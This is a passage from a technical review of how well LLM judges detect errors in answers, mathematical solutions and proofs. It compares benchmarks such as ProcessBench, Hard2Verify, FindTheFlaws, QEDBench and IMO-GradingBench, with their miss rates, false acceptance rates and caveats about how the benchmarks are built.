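With the plain single-answer prompt, GPT-4-Turbo apparently missed 124 reasoning errors, in that they did not lower its score, but its explanations reported a mistake in 47 of those cases. For writing errors, the figure was 36 of 303. The explanations and scores therefore disagreed more often for reasoning errors. Counting these cases as detected would reduce the miss rate from 25% to about 18% for reasoning and from 57% to 51% for writing. Among errors that had not lowered the score, the explanations reported a mistake for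 15 of the 34 wrong calculations and 16 of the 43 wrong final answers.

The prompt also affected the gap. When GPT-4-Turbo was prompted to look for made-up content in factual answers, its explanations mentioned a mistake in 111 of the 356 cases where the score had not changed, compared with 21 of 260 with the plain prompt. Directing attention to an error made the judge more likely to mention it, but not more likely to lower the score. Both counts are probably too high, because GPT-3.5-Turbo checked the explanations for any reported mistake, which might not have been the inserted one.

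More recent work on mathematics also distinguishes finding an error from deciding how many marks to deduct for it. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), four newer judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored students' solutions after listing the correct and incorrect reasoning. Experts reviewed cases in which a judge and the human graders differed by at least two marks, and sorted these disagreements into four categories, one of which was the severity of errors. A judge's explanation can therefore help someone find mistakes even when the score is high. A program that uses only the score, for example to reward a model during training, does not benefit from the explanation.

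### Newer judges and images

Two of the FBI researchers later ran a similar experiment with judges that can interpret images. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) altered over 4,000 outputs, which were either answers about images or generated images, and human annotators checked the changes. Some altered answers described a red car as blue or reversed cause and effect, and some altered images had shadows pointing towards the light. The four judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5, all at their highest reasoning settings.

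| Set-up | Errors missed in answers about images | Errors missed in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, plain prompt | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| Single answer, general rubric | 37–48% | 46–56% |
| Single answer, separate criteria | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| Pairwise, plain prompt | 13–23% | 32–36% |
| Pairwise, separate criteria | 12–16% | 18–26% |
| Reference-guided | 15–22% | 22–30% |

The ranges cover the four judges. As in FBI, a general rubric often made judges miss more errors in single-answer scoring. Unlike in FBI, scoring separate criteria made them miss fewer, and pairwise comparison with separate criteria did better than using a reference. For written answers, single-answer scoring missed errors about visible details and context most often, and errors of reasoning, such as wrong numbers or causes, less often. For images, physical impossibilities were hardest to catch.

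Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison, but their results for harmless changes weaken the case for it. In plain comparisons of written answers, only 13% to 18% of harmless changes left the verdict unaffected, about the same as for damaging ones. A judge that reacts to nearly every difference will have a low miss rate whether or not it recognises the errors. Some of the harmless changes may have made the answers slightly worse, since the researchers were trying to damage the answers, but the annotators had decided that these changes deserved no penalty. Single-answer scoring had the same problem to a lesser degree. With the plain prompt, scores changed for 50% to 57% of harmless changes and 56% to 68% of damaging ones.

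With more reasoning, judges missed fewer errors when they scored written answers one at a time, but generally missed more in pairwise comparisons. Judges again mentioned some errors in their explanations that their scores did not reflect, mostly in single-answer scoring.

The researchers also replaced the reference with a different correct answer, which is closer to real use than comparing a damaged copy with its own original. For written answers, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate from 15% to 19% and Qwen3.5's from 22% to 23%. For images, it reduced misses for both judges. References may therefore have helped judges in FBI partly because they were the undamaged originals.

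### Newer judges and text

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges released in 2024 and 2025 on 2,092 text questions, including grade-school mathematics, medicine, law and logical fallacies. GPT-4o expanded each correct answer into a short explanation, then wrote a flawed version that contained an invented fact, reversed the logic, overstated the claim or left out a qualification. The judges had to choose the better answer. Most chose correctly over 90% of the time on most measures, which suggests that they can now detect many simple inserted errors.

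The judges' accuracy differed more on harder pairs. On 139 pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to make the errors subtler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 76% of the time, GPT-4o 60%, and GPT-4o-mini 51%, which is close to chance.

Reversed logic was not consistently harder to detect than invented facts. On a set of 245 pairs, five of the seven judges scored higher on reversed logic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, scoring 87% on logic and 92% on facts. The researchers included only pairs that at least one of the judges had got wrong, so the scores do not represent ordinary performance. The set also contained few logic errors.

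Missing qualifications were a more persistent problem. Among the 139 harder pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 81% of those with an invented fact but only 37% of those with a missing qualification, a small sample of 30 pairs. An omission leaves no false sentence for the judge to find. FBI reports a similar result. When given a reference, GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 52% of answers with an important fact removed, compared with 11% across all factual errors.

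Li, Liu and colleagues did not insert spelling or grammar mistakes, so their results cannot show whether newer judges still miss more writing errors than reasoning errors.

### How inserted errors differ from natural ones

A judge's miss rate depends partly on which model wrote the errors. When Li, Liu and colleagues used Claude instead of GPT-4o to write flawed answers, the judges' accuracy was up to 40 points lower, even though the errors were rated about as subtle. The ranking of the judges stayed much the same on most measures. Tests with inserted errors can therefore help people choose between judges, even if they don't measure how many errors a judge would miss in practice.

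An inserted error often conflicts with the correct text around it. If a solution says that 2 + 3 = 6 and then continues as though the sum were 5, a judge can notice the contradiction without solving the problem. When a model makes a genuine mistake, the later steps may follow from it. The judge may also be prone to the same mistake, as when GPT-4 added up the book prices and reached the same wrong total as the chatbot. A model asked to insert an error into a correct answer is unlikely to reproduce mistakes of this kind. But some experiments select subtle errors, while natural ones can be glaring. Inserted errors may therefore make a judge look either better or worse than it would be in use.

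The mix of errors is also artificial. FBI contains 100 spelling errors and 149 calculation errors because the researchers created that many, not because models make them in that proportion. Its main finding, that judges missed more than half of the errors on average, would change with a different mix.

Judges may also need information that an altered answer doesn't contain. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted eight types of error into the actions of AI agents that work with patients' electronic records. Some errors did not show in the agent's final answer, and judges could detect them only with the data that the record system had returned. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped little.

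Finally, a judge can lower an answer's score without rejecting the answer. In FBI's single-answer scoring, a drop from 10 to 9 counts as catching the error, but a developer who accepts everything above 7 would still accept the damaged answer. The researchers can also see the drop only because they have the undamaged original and its score, which a user who asks a judge to check one new solution doesn't have.

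## Tests of finding the wrong step in mathematics and logic

A stricter test of a judge's reasoning is to show it a single solution, divided into numbered steps, and ask it to identify the first wrong step or say that every step is correct. The judge has no correct version to compare the solution with, and it can't pass by slightly lowering a score.

### The task and its score

Suppose a solution contains two lines:

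1. 12 × 15 = 170
2. 170 + 20 = 190

The first line is wrong, because 12 × 15 = 180. The arithmetic in the second line is correct, but it uses a wrong number. Whether the second line counts as an error is debatable, but line 1 is clearly the first wrong step. A judge that knows the total should be 200 can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing where. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) also distinguishes finding the source of a mistake from merely noticing a later failure.

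*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; not the MT-Bench team) defined the score that later tests have adopted. One of its problems is to find a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution to be checked correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and gets 28 instead of 152. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, found the error by trying the rule on 30°, since cos 30° is positive and cos 150° is negative.

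The score combines two rates. If a judge names the right step in a share *a* of flawed solutions and accepts a share *b* of sound ones, its score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

The score is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of errors a judge locates and the share of sound solutions it accepts. Rates of 40% and 90% give a score of about 55%, compared with an ordinary average of 65%. Because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower rate, a judge can't make up for missing errors by accepting all the sound solutions. On grade-school problems, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted every sound solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, for a score of 26.8%. Llama 3.1 8B located 44.4% of the errors but accepted only 6.2% of the sound solutions, for a score of 10.9%. Many papers call this score F1, although it differs from the usual F1.

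Finding the first wrong step in a solution is harder than judging that the solution is wrong. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a method that uses only a step's position can find the first wrong step in 19% to 23% of ProcessBench's flawed solutions, depending on the source of the problems. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, found it in 52% of the flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 33% of those to the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH.

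### From early tests to ProcessBench

Tyen and colleagues, who created the BIG-Bench Mistake test, found that models could not locate their own reasoning errors but could correct them when told where they were. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, reports a similar result in four small models. The models stated their confidence after each step, and at their first wrong step it averaged between 95% and almost 100%. They recovered 4 to 22 percentage points more often when Theron changed the stated confidence at that step to 10% than when it was changed to 95%. But inserting doubt after a sound step made them abandon valid reasoning, and their success rates fell by up to 23 points. The main obstacle for these models was therefore detecting the error, since they could often repair it once the wrong step was marked as doubtful.

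Before ProcessBench, collections of solutions for testing whether a model can find the wrong step were small or artificial. One had 90 complete solutions with human labels, and another had 516 with synthetic errors. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two collections of olympiad-level problems. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step. They counted missing conditions and justifications as errors, as well as wrong calculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts.

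The annotators also found the task hard. They hesitated so much over the competition problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Even then, the first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 80% of the sound ones. The researchers added annotators, up to five per solution, until three agreed. They discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total, so the remaining errors are probably easier to locate than typical ones.

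GPT-4o averaged 61.9 over the four sources, falling from 79.2 on grade-school problems to 53.5 on Omni-MATH. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 87.9 and scored 82.4 on Omni-MATH. The weaker judges failed in different ways. On Omni-MATH, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 91% of sound solutions and located 28% of errors, while GPT-4o accepted 66% and located 45%.

Scores on ProcessBench have hardly risen since. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with extended reasoning switched on. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 84.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 81.0, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 80.1, all below o1-mini's score from 2024. GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be worse at mathematics than o1-mini, so the remaining gap probably has as much to do with prompts and disputed labels as with ability. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong, particularly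 on the hardest problems.

The easier half of ProcessBench, its GSM8K and MATH parts, is now largely solved. Theron tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from these parts and gave it reference solutions. It accepted 97 of 100 sound solutions and named the exact wrong step in 85 of 100 flawed ones, for a score of about 91. In nine of the other 15 flawed solutions, it was one step off, which may reflect uncertainty about where an error begins. Without references, o1-mini had already scored 93.2 on GSM8K and 88.9 on MATH.

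### Harder problems and longer solutions

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for an open-ended answer such as a proof. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong. They counted any step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong, so both lines in the example above would count as wrong.

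The table shows harmonic-mean scores for three tasks: marking every step, deciding whether the whole solution is correct, and naming the first wrong step.

| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
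| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on the same task here. The weaker judges accepted nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1's published figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones. This fits the common complaint about LLM judges, but GPT-5's results from the same year do not.

Process reward models, trained to score each step of a solution, also did badly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The two benchmarks differ in their solutions as well as their problems, since stronger models wrote the solutions in Hard2Verify. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three solvers, and its mistakes were the easiest for judges to catch.

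In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated the every-step test with newer models. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5. With their own prompt, which asks for a list of specific defects instead of a verdict on each step, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is well below the 83.1 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored with the original prompt.

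The strict marking may explain part of that difference. A judge that reports only line 1 of the example has found the actual mistake, but Hard2Verify counts line 2 as a second error that the judge missed. Opus 4.6's results fit this explanation because 82% of the steps it flagged were wrong, but it flagged only 63% of the wrong steps. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and Opus 4.6 may also have overlooked separate mistakes.

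DeltaBench is further from being solved. It contains 1,236 long pieces of model reasoning about science, mathematics, programming and general problems, in which people marked the errors. Wang and colleagues report a score of 58.4 for Opus 4.6. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey, lists a score of 48.7 for GPT-4o under a different scoring procedure.

PRMBench requires finding every wrong step, not just the first, according to *GPRM* (2026). Its creators used a model to insert errors into correct solutions, so it shares the weaknesses of other tests with inserted errors. In the survey, GPT-4o scores 66.8, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scores 67.8, and an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 scores 68.8. Extended reasoning therefore seems to have helped much less than on ProcessBench, where o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 26 points.

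### Rejecting a solution for the right reason

A judge can reject a flawed solution because of a step that is sound. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, measured separately whether judges rejected flawed solutions and whether they identified the error. One of their datasets has 95 questions from mathematics, science, engineering and finance. Each question comes with an expert's solution and a copy of it in which GPT-4 inserted an error that the researchers then checked.

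| Judge | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Error correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77% | 99% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 95% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 94% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 82% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 85% | 48% |

The last two columns both refer to the flawed solutions. OpenAI's o3-mini rejected almost all of them but identified the error in only three-quarters. A Claude model checked the judges' explanations against the known errors and may have failed to recognise some correct ones. But when a model was given both the sound and the flawed solution, its choice of first error matched the researchers' 93% of the time, so most of the errors were identifiable.

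All five judges also rejected many sound solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected almost half of them, so its 94% rejection rate for flawed solutions partly reflects a general tendency to reject.

A judge's tendency to accept or reject solutions varies from one test to another. Llama 3.3 70B passed nearly every step in Hard2Verify but rejected a third of the sound solutions here. On difficult medical questions from the same study, it accepted all 62 correct answers and 76% of the flawed ones. A judge's false acceptance rate in one subject is therefore a poor predictor of its rate in another.

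### Deduction and other kinds of logic

Most of these tests involve mathematics, where a judge can often recalculate a result. Logic puzzles test more directly whether a judge can tell if a conclusion follows. Sun and colleagues collected 3,595 solutions from 15 models in nine subjects, five of which were kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution and discussed their disagreements.

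The deductive problems involve deciding whether a conclusion must follow from a set of premises. The inductive ones involve finding a general rule behind some examples, the abductive ones finding the cause of an observation, and the analogical ones finding a matching relationship. The table gives harmonic-mean scores with extended reasoning switched on.

| Judge | ProcessBench | Deduction | Induction | Abduction | Analogy |
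|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 50.1 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 41.0 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 43.0 | 73.8 | 69.7 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 39.4 | 49.1 | 32.9 | 57.3 |

Every judge did much worse on deduction than on mathematics. This may be partly because the deductive solutions are long. They average 21 steps, compared with 11 for induction, so a judge has more chances to make a mistake, such as objecting to a sound step. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the deductive problems come from FOLIO, a collection that excludes questions requiring outside facts.

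GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash more often objected to a step before the first error than missed the error. When a solution in any of the nine subjects contained an invalid inference, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning objected to an earlier step 44% of the time. It missed the first wrong step, by naming a later one or none, 17% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash objected too early in 26% of cases and missed the step in 23%. The usual complaint that judges overlook errors is truer of the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which objected too early in 17% of cases and missed the step in 56%.

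Some of the early objections may be justified. The annotators of the logic problems had bachelor's degrees and training for the task, and all three agreed on 76% of the deductive solutions. If a model flagged a real gap that the annotators had accepted, its answer would be marked wrong. The low scores on deduction therefore show that the models often disagree with the annotators about where an argument first fails, but are weaker evidence that the models can't recognise invalid logic.

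FindTheFlaws also tests whether judges can follow formal rules, using arguments about the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Models from 2024 and early 2025 correctly classified 68% to 84% of the sentences in these arguments, compared with 92% for individual Lojban experts. Recchia and colleagues found no other dataset in their collection on which every model fell so clearly short of the experts.

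### Which kinds of error judges miss

LSR-Ben's annotators also recorded the type of each error. The table shows how often four judges missed the first wrong step, excluding cases where they objected too early. None of the judges used extended reasoning.

| Judge | Wrong calculation | Invalid inference | Contradicts the question | Wrong outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.2% | 16.5% | 10.8% | 15.5% |
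| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 22.8% | 20.5% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.9% | 28.1% | 23.5% | 30.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 33.7% | 36.2% |

On average, these judges missed wrong calculations more often than invalid inferences. Extended reasoning was off, which left them little room to redo a calculation, so the pattern might change with it on. The two error types also come from different subjects, since most of the wrong calculations are in chemistry and physics, while errors in the logic problems are nearly all invalid inferences. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception. Wrong calculations were the error type it missed least often, so the order of difficulty isn't the same for every judge.

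A judge can often expose an invalid inference with a counterexample, as QwQ did with the cosine rule. In a more advanced case from Wang and colleagues, a solution to an olympiad problem included the claim that every root of a certain family of equations, apart from 1, has absolute value below 1. The rest of the solution depended on this claim. The judge disproved it by trying the smallest equation in the family, *r*² + *r* − 2 = 0, which factors into (*r* − 1)(*r* + 2) = 0 and so has −2 as a root.

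A proof that omits a case, like one that omits a qualification, may contain no false statement to refute. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an olympiad proof that split a number into a whole part and a remainder. It dealt with an odd whole part and a large remainder but left out an even whole part with a small remainder. The human annotators noticed the gap, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step. To catch this kind of error, a judge has to work out which cases the proof needs and check that the solution covers each one.

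Seed-OSS-36B also accepted an unjustified generalisation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that two polynomials were equal at a single point and concluded that their coefficients must match. This does not follow, because *x*² and *x* are equal when *x* is 1 but are different polynomials. Pandit and colleagues report that this judge repeatedly accepted partly justified claims. They give examples but no miss rates for each type of error, so it is unclear how much harder it is to catch a missing case than a wrong calculation.

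### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A solution can contain a wrong step and still end with the right answer. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. It also turns 26/65 into the correct 2/5, but 36/64 into the incorrect 3/4. A program that compares only final answers would pass the first two solutions, because it can't distinguish a proof from a lucky guess or from two mistakes that cancel out.

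Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. In ProcessBench, they made up 3.5% of right-answer solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Checking the final answer is therefore a reasonable substitute for checking the reasoning on grade-school problems, but a poor one on olympiad problems.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Of their solutions to 146 competition problems with definite answers, 80.1% had the right answer but only 39.7% had sound reasoning throughout. The models reached the right answer on 13 of the 31 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, but graduate students with competition experience found flaws in all 13 solutions.

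Across the whole dataset, which also includes proofs, the main fault was a logical fallacy in 59.8% of the flawed solutions and guessing in 34.1%. A model might, for example, find a pattern in a few small cases and state it as a general result. Only about 6% of the flawed solutions had some other main fault, such as a wrong calculation, circular reasoning or a mishandled inequality. Tests made up mostly of arithmetic slips would therefore be a poor measure of how well a judge can check these models' work.

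Guo and colleagues also looked at problems from OpenMathReasoning, a collection that developers use to train models. They write that 57.7% of the sampled solutions contained flaws, but their table gives 57.7% as the share of right-answer solutions with *sound* reasoning. The counts support the table, since 30 of 52 right-answer solutions were sound and about 42% were flawed. That is still a large share for material that other models may learn from.

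Judges caught many of the flawed solutions in this dataset, though their scores depend partly on how many solutions were flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 83.3% and o1-mini reached 60.8% (this is the ordinary F1, with a flawed solution as the positive case). Gemini's 97.5% on the IMO problems means little, because the published figures imply that at least 59 of those 62 solutions were flawed, and a judge that marked all 62 as flawed would have scored as well. On the two easier sets, where more of the solutions were sound, Gemini scored about 71% and 70%.

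The same problem affects the training of judges. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model, was trained on labels that estimate how often a model would reach the right final answer from each step. A wrong step that doesn't change the answer can therefore receive a good label. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues trained a model of the same size on human labels for each step. It scored 56.5 on ProcessBench, while Math-Shepherd scored 31.5, though other differences between the two models may also have contributed to the gap.

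Newer models still reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, if the judges are right. Wang and colleagues had a panel of four models check 1,920 solutions to problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The panel found a defect in 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers and in 505 of the 1,536 with correct answers, or 33%. No human experts checked these findings. The solutions were also long pieces of reasoning, so some of the defects may be false starts that the model later corrected.

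Faulty reasoning seems harder to identify, for people as well as models, when the conclusion is right. FindTheFlaws includes a test in which the judge reads an argument about whether a computer program works and explains what is wrong with the argument. On the full set, which includes many arguments with wrong conclusions, o3-mini identified the fault 60% of the time, the same rate as human programmers. On 314 arguments that reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning (for example, by blaming the wrong line for a real bug), o3-mini identified the fault 24% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 7% and the programmers 26%. The programmers' low score suggests that experts often disagree about what the fault is, so the models' scores partly reflect uncertainty about the correct answer.

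## Comparison with experts who grade proofs and exam answers

Besides finding a proof's first wrong step, a grader has to decide how serious an error is and whether the proof should still pass. Experts have graded thousands of proofs written by models, and comparing their verdicts with those of LLM judges shows how often the judges accept flawed work. The rates vary widely. On university-level proofs, the best of seven judges accepted 38% of those that experts had failed. On olympiad proofs, two inexpensive judges that were given a correct solution accepted about 10% and 18% of the flawed ones.

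### University-level proofs

The 38% comes from QEDBench, a test by Gonzalez and colleagues with 272 problems in ten subjects, including analysis, algebra, probability and graph theory. The researchers took the problems from textbooks and graduate examinations and reworded them to make memorised solutions less useful. Five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral-level study, spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

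The experts gave each proof a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof with one small oversight got 0.9 and passed, while a proof with one isolated error got 0.75 and failed. In a problem about paths in a graph with *n* vertices, for example, a proof could pass even if it ignored that *n*/2 is not a whole number when *n* is odd. It would fail if it had a wrong bound, even one that was easy to repair. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

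Each judge received a proof and a rubric for that problem, but no reference solution. It had to reply with only a score before the researchers asked for an explanation. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, accepted 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 39.6% and Llama 4 Maverick 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest false rejection rate, at 12.3%. The published pass rates imply false rejection rates of about 9% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 2% for Llama 4 Maverick.

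The researchers then tried a stricter rubric, which required judges to penalise advanced theorems used without derivation. The table shows all seven judges' results under this rubric. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the two published error rates.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 81.6% | 34.4% | 11.0% | 77% |
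| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.7% | 41.1% | 7.7% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5% | 41.5% | 7.9% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 80.6% | 39.4% | 10.1% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.9% | 35.1% | 16.1% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 76.9% | 59.5% | 6.3% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.9% | 72.1% | 3.4% | 62% |

Percentage agreement again does not show most of the differences. Llama 4 Maverick matched the experts' verdicts 75% of the time but accepted nearly three-quarters of the flawed proofs.

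The stricter rubric reduced GPT-5.2 Pro's false acceptance rate by about four points and raised its false rejection rate by about two, so its balanced accuracy hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 changed similarly. Both judges became harsher without becoming much better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones.

Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that a judge's own standard for a good proof overrides its instructions. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because the experts graded only with the original rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter rubric perfectly would have moved away from the experts' scores. The two rubrics could also be very similar. For the graph problem, both require the same proof by induction.

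The researchers ruled out some other explanations for the judges' leniency. The judges were just as lenient when they had to answer pass or fail instead of choosing from six scores. They also showed little favouritism towards models from their own family, with the largest effect being 0.03 points, for Gemini. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher scores to proofs that were dense with mathematical notation, but the density of notation accounts for less than 3% of the variation in their scores.

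### Differences between subjects

Judges were most lenient in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 higher than the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 gave scores about 0.15 lower than the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous, and that in complex analysis they penalise proofs for leaving out routine steps that experts take for granted.

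Some of this pattern could arise even if a judge were equally good in every subject. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of flawed proofs and rejects 10% of sound ones. It would pass 55% of the proofs in a subject where 30% are sound, and so look lenient, but 85% in a subject where 90% are sound, and so look harsh. The models' proofs were often flawed in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 27% of the problems, and were nearly all sound in complex analysis. The samples are also small. Judging from the published pass rates, there were probably only 11 combinatorics problems.

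### Credit for worthless answers

Some of the judges' scores are hard to defend under any rubric. When a model failed to produce a proof, its submission was sometimes only the problem statement and an error message. The experts gave these submissions 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5 for stating the problem. It also gave 0.25 to a coherent proof of an unrelated theorem.

One analysis problem was to construct a function that belongs to the space *L*<sup>*p*</sup> but to no other *L*<sup>*q*</sup>. GPT-5.2 Pro correctly explained that a proposed function failed for every *q* smaller than *p*, but still gave the solution half marks. All these scores are below the pass mark, so they raise the judge's average score but not its false acceptance rate.

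Other generous scores did turn a fail into a pass. In a graph theory problem, the expert gave all five solutions 0.5 because none of them assumed that the graph was connected. A Claude judge gave one of them 0.9 and praised its structure without mentioning the missing assumption. In a few QEDBench problems, the statement to be proved was false, which is a separate difficulty for judges.

### Olympiad proofs

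IMO-GradingBench, introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), tests judges on harder problems that need less background theory. The researchers collected 1,000 solutions to 30 olympiad-level problems, all written by Google's models. Experts marked each solution out of 7, and the researchers grouped the marks into four grades: correct (7), almost correct (4 to 6), partly correct (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). Each grade has roughly the same number of solutions, so a judge that guessed at random would be right about 25% of the time.

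The judges saw only the problem and the solution. OpenAI's o3 chose the right grade most often, 54.0% of the time, compared with 50.2% for a version of Gemini that had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and 44.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gold-medal version had the smallest average error, about 1.3 marks out of 7, so its wrong grades tended to be closer to the right ones than o3's were.

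Luong and colleagues report a much better result for an automatic grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. They compared the average scores that the grader and the experts gave to 14 models, and found correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 on two sets of 30 problems. Averaging can hide errors on individual proofs. If a judge's errors on single proofs are independent and have a standard deviation of two marks, its average over 30 proofs will typically be off by only about 0.4. The grader also tended to mark too high, which a correlation does not show.

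Even with a reference, this grader missed some plain logical errors. In one problem, positive numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *t* satisfy the condition that 2(*x* + *y* + *z* + *t*) is at least *xyzt*. The solution correctly stated that *x* + *y* + *z* + *t* is at least four times the fourth root of *xyzt*, but then concluded that eight times this root is at least *xyzt*. That does not follow, because knowing that both quantities are at most 2(*x* + *y* + *z* + *t*) does not establish which is larger. If *x* is 100 and the other numbers are 1, the condition holds (206 is at least 100), but eight times the fourth root is only about 25. The expert gave the solution 0, while the grader called the step correct.

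The grader could also be too harsh on unexpected methods. One geometry solution used a different method from the reference solution and relied on a lemma that lacked a necessary condition. The expert saw that the missing condition was easy to supply and gave 6 marks. The grader gave 0 because the lemma was false as written.

### Cheap judges with a reference solution

Benjamin Grayzel used IMO-GradingBench to test whether inexpensive judges can replace leading ones. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, each judge saw the problem, a reference solution and a general rubric, but not the problem's marking scheme. It had to give 0, 1, 6 or 7 marks, and a proof passed with 6 or more. The table gives the results for a sample of 200 solutions.

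| Judge | Agreement with experts on pass or fail | Kappa | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.65 | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The first two judges did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at about a hundredth and a fiftieth of the cost, respectively. The sample is too small to rank the top four. The result for gpt-oss-120B was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%. The two leading models' rankings of the proofs were slightly closer to the experts' rankings, but this advantage might not hold in a larger sample.

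Grayzel tested only the three cheap judges on all 1,000 solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came first with 87.3% agreement, ahead of gpt-oss-120B with 84.2%. The order changed again on ProofBench, a second collection of 435 competition proofs, where Gemma-4-31B went from last to first and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from first to last. Choosing a judge based on one benchmark is therefore risky, even when the next task looks similar.

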